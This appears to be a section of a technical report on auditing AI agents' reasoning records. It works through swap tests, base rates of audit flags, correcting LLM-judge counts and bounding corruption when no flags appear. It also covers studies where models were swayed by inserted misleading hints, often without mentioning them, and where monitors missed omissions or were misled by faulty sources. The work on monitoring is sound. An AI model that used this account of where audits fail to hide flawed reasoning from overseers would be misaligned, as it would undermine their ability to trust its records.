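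Suppose the agent handles 1,000 orders, of which 50 are between 8,000 and 10,000 euros. It gets 46 of those 50 wrong with the false limit and 2 wrong with the true limit, and it makes 10 mistakes on the other orders in both cases. The false limit therefore raises the error rate by 4.4 percentage points across all orders, but by 88 points in the band where the two limits lead to different decisions. A test that used only 12,400-euro orders would find no effect.

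An agent's answers vary by chance, so the tester should also run the corrected version twice and count how many answers change. The flawed and corrected records must be identical except for the premise. Any line that states the answer must also match, because Garcia showed that this line alone can strongly influence a reader.

The calendar experiment by Xu and colleagues was close to a swap test, since it compared agents with current and outdated experience. Inherited mistakes also matter in programming. In *ChainSWE* (2026), agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. The paper attributes 48 percent of failures on later bugs (318 of 663) to the state in which earlier fixes had left the code, though the agents inherited code rather than reasoning records.

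The same method can test the audit as a whole. The tester runs the downstream tasks with the store from before the audit, then with the store from after it. The difference in results includes both the benefit of removing false premises and the harm of removing true ones by mistake.

### How many flags are real

Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 stored records are corrupted, and an audit flags 4 percent of the corrupted records and 2 percent of the clean ones.

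- There are 100 corrupted records, and the audit flags 100 × 0.04 = 4 of them.
- There are 9,900 clean records, and the audit flags 9,900 × 0.02 = 198 of them.

Only 4 of the 202 flags are correct, or 2 percent. A random sample of 202 records would contain 2 corrupted ones on average, so the audit finds just two more than chance and leaves 96 in the store. Real filters can be this weak. For example, perplexity did not help Chaudhari and colleagues tell altered training traces from clean ones.

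Even a much better audit produces many false flags when corruption is rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1 percent of runs were faulty, 25 percent of the best judge's warnings would be real, rising to 63 percent if 5 percent of runs were faulty. If 1 percent of records are corrupted, an audit that detects 80 percent of them can wrongly flag only about 0.8 percent of the sound records if half its flags are to be correct.

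This calculation assumes that the operator knows the share of corrupted records and that both rates from the test hold in the store. It gives expected numbers, and the actual number of corrupted records found by the audit in the example would usually be between 1 and 8.

### Correcting a judge's count

An operator may want to know how many steps are flawed without identifying each one. Suppose a judge flags 30 percent of steps. Its sensitivity, the share of flawed steps it flags, is 80 percent. Its specificity, the share of sound steps it passes, is 90 percent. If the true share of flawed steps is *t*, the flags consist of 80 percent of the flawed steps and 10 percent of the sound ones:

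0.30 = 0.80*t* + 0.10(1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for LLM judges:

*t* = (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.70, or about 29 percent

The correction is small only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel at this rate. If the judge flagged 12 percent of steps, the corrected share would be about 3 percent.

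The sensitivity and specificity are estimated from hand-labelled steps, so they have their own margin of error. If people labelled 100 flawed and 100 sound steps and the judge then labelled 10,000, Lee and colleagues' proposed interval would run from about 21 to 35 percent. Having the judge label more steps would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 hand labels.

That interval assumes independent steps, but steps from the same record often share errors, so the true uncertainty is larger. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of individual comparisons. A purchasing audit could resample whole records in the same way.

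The correction also assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the labelled steps as on the rest. If the operator measured the 80 percent sensitivity on planted errors, but the judge catches only half of the natural ones, the same flags imply that 50 percent of steps are flawed (0.20 / 0.40), not 29 percent.

According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), weak judges make the calculation unstable. With a sensitivity of 50 percent and a specificity of 60 percent, the divisor is only 0.10. Raising the flag rate from 42 to 44 percent doubles the corrected share from 20 to 40 percent. If a check never flags anything, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the formula can't recover the true rate.

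### What an audit without flags can prove

Suppose an audit checks 300 records, flags none, and is known to detect 40 percent of corrupted ones. If a share *c* of all records is corrupted, each record has a probability of 0.4*c* of being corrupted and flagged. The upper bound is the largest *c* that would still leave a 5 percent chance of seeing no such flag:

(1 − 0.4*c*)^300 = 0.05, so *c* is about 2.5 percent

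A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same result. With no flags in *n* records, the 95 percent upper bound on the flag rate is about 3/*n*, here 1 percent. Dividing that by the detection rate gives an upper bound of 2.5 percent on the share of corrupted records, so a store of 10,000 records could still contain 250 corrupted ones. To lower this second bound to 1 percent, the same audit would have to check about 750 records without flagging any.

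The calculation requires a random sample of independent records. If 300 notes all copied their limit from one source, they count as only one check of that limit. The calculation also treats the 40 percent catch rate as exact. If reviewers estimated it from 50 naturally corrupted records, and the audit caught 20 of them, the true rate could be as low as 28 percent, and the bound would rise to about 3.5 percent.

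### Being swayed and mentioning it

Two models can be equally accurate and still leave very different evidence for an auditor. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a paper at an ICML 2026 workshop, separate two questions about content that someone has inserted into a task:

- Susceptibility: did the content turn a previously correct answer into a wrong one?
- Acknowledgment: does the trace explicitly refer to the content and call it irrelevant or wrong?

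They gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 500 grade-school maths problems, each with three kinds of insertion: irrelevant sentences, a number close to the answer, and a friend's wrong answer. Susceptibility was almost the same, 1.3 percent for GPT-4o and 1.2 percent for Claude. Acknowledgment was 13.0 and 75.0 percent. The counts below follow from the published rates:

| Trials out of 1,500 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
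|---|---|---|
| Swayed, content acknowledged | 4 | 10 |
| Swayed, content not acknowledged | 15 | 8 |
| Not swayed, content acknowledged | about 191 | about 1,115 |
| Not swayed, content not acknowledged | about 1,290 | about 367 |

An accuracy score combines the last two rows, but a reader of Claude's traces would usually learn that the task contained something suspicious, while a reader of GPT-4o's usually would not. A model judge assigned the acknowledgment labels, and the researchers agreed with it on 49 of 50 traces they labelled themselves. Too few answers were swayed to compare the models' acknowledgment rates on those answers.

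An acknowledgment in the text is weak evidence of what caused the answer. Claude may simply comment more on everything it reads. In tests on images, *Beyond What They Say* (2026) found that naming a misleading cue did not reveal whether the model had adopted or rejected it. Rates also depend on the type of hint inserted. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models followed hints that appealed to the wish to please the user 45.5 percent of the time and acknowledged them 43.6 percent of the time. They followed hints from a supposed authority 40.9 percent of the time and acknowledged them 71.8 percent of the time.

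Which text the auditor keeps also matters. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that reasoning traces mentioned inserted claims far more often than the visible replies did.

The diagnostic can miss answer-preserving corruption. An agent that adopts the 8,000-euro limit and correctly sends the 12,400-euro order for approval counts as "not swayed", and so does one that checks the policy and rejects the limit. Acknowledgment would help separate them if the second agent wrote down its objection. To find out whether a silent agent adopted the limit, the tester has to give it a 9,000-euro order too. *Towards Agentic Failure Analysis*, another workshop account of the same experiment, states that it did not test agents working over several steps.

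### What each kind of check catches, misses and costs

Text audits range from simple programs to LLM judges. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes automatic checks of individual claims that take 22 to 25 milliseconds each but can't establish that the reasoning starts from valid premises. Judges are slower and often overlook omissions. In the study by Park and colleagues, models identified contradictions in 100 percent of calls, invented details in 95.6 percent, and omissions in only 28.4 percent. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), judges passed 78 to 99 percent of solutions with a required calculation removed. However, the judges were asked whether the answer followed, and a reader could often infer the missing step.

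Outside evidence helps only if it is complete. Shah and colleagues removed 24 replacements from a register of standards, so it listed outdated documents as current. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations when it had only the documents' titles, dates and summaries, but just 1 when it also had the faulty register. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 17 without the register and 9 with it. An auditor relying on an outdated purchasing policy could make the same mistake.

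Dependence tests need repeated runs. The design used by von Recum and colleagues takes 280 continuations per trace. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test for arithmetic that needs less computation. The test treats the trace as a program, uses it to predict the answer to a slightly changed question, and compares that prediction with the model's own answer. A valid change existed for only 71 percent of questions.

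| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | Wrong answers and end states | Every flaw that leaves the answer correct | Very low once the right answer is available |
| Text audit | Contradictions, wrong calculations, false facts the judge knows | False premises that fit the rest of the record, many omissions | Milliseconds for a simple program, one or more model calls for a judge |
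| Outside-evidence check | False figures, misquoted rules, actions that never happened | Errors and gaps in the source, bad inferences from true premises | A lookup or model call per claim, plus keeping the source current |
| Dependence test | Stated reasons that did not affect the answer | False premises that this answer did not need, and whether a premise is true | Several reruns for each statement |
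| Human review | Unexpected faults, and claims the reviewer knows or looks up | Many flaws behind correct answers, especially omissions | Minutes for a short record, over an hour for a long log |

Checks that miss different faults work well together. In Ghafouri's test, the rule-based check caught 71 percent of the planted faults and a majority vote of the judges caught 87 percent, but together they caught 97 percent. The rules caught none of the wrong medical codes and the judges caught all of them, but the rules caught 70 percent of misreported values, compared with only 35 percent for the judges' vote. Adding more judges helped much less because they tended to miss the same faults. All six together reached a paired discrimination of about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best judge alone.
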